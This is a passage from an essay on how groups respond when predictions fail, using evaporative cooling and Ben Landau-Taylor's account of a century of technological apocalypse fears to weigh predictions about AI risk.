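A group can appear to grow more fervent even as each of its members becomes less so. Yudkowsky called this "evaporative cooling" in an essay that, as *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out, relied on Festinger's study, though the idea does not depend on it. Suppose five members of a group are 90 percent sure of a prediction and five are 50 percent sure, for an average of 70 percent. The prediction fails, everyone's confidence drops by 10 points, and the five least confident members leave. The average rises to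 80 percent, although every member responded sensibly. A critic who compares a movement before and after a missed date could easily mistake this for stubbornness, so a fair test has to follow the same people, including those who leave.

Advocates will soon face such a test, since Kurzweil's deadline for the Turing test and the end of Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence are only a few years away. Researchers could ask advocates now how a failed prediction would change their expectations, and ask them again afterwards. They could also ask doubters how a successful one would change theirs. Anyone who thought in 2012 that human-level AI was improbable because machines were poor at conversation and programming should now be less doubtful, since that evidence no longer holds.

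### A century of technological apocalypses

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor compares fears about AI with earlier fears of technology. He finds that the public first expected technology to destroy civilization after the First World War, when politicians and writers warned that the next war would end it. Later generations feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, resource exhaustion, nuclear winter and a planet too hot to live on. AI became another such fear after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

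In his account, these fears develop in a similar way. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then offer a vivid scenario for how it could happen within a decade or two, with weaker arguments and many caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the scenario without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though no one has refuted the original argument. This fits Kelly's account of failed prophecies much better than Festinger's.

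Landau-Taylor considers medieval and later Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment only a loose match, because they hoped for a perfect world and expected Christ to create it. He still thinks the psychological effects on believers were very similar. His dates also make it hard to trace fears about AI simply to Christianity. Europe was more religious in the 1770s and the 1860s than in the 1920s, and industry was already changing people's lives by the 1860s, yet he finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in either period. Religious tradition may have shaped the story of such an apocalypse, but people apparently came to believe it only because of a mechanized war.

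The history supports his warning against moving from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", but it is weaker evidence against predictions of doom than it looks, partly because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Some of the dangers also shrank because people acted on the warnings, so a list of disasters that never happened can include successful warnings as well as false alarms. Palladium notes that wealthy countries made industry filter and treat its waste, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

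Landau-Taylor also claims that, without their questionable assumptions, experts who expect an AI apocalypse soon "just kind of feel a vibe". That is too harsh for 2026, when researchers have measured how quickly AI is improving and how much it speeds up work inside one leading company. But those measurements concern what machines can do, and predicting extinction also requires an argument about what they would do to people. Landau-Taylor agrees that each prediction should be assessed on its technical merits, regardless of how the others turned out.

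If public worry about AI lasts the usual twenty or thirty years, most people will stop worrying between 2042 and 2052. They would stop because they were bored with a disaster that had not arrived, so their loss of interest would be no better evidence about the danger than their alarm had been.
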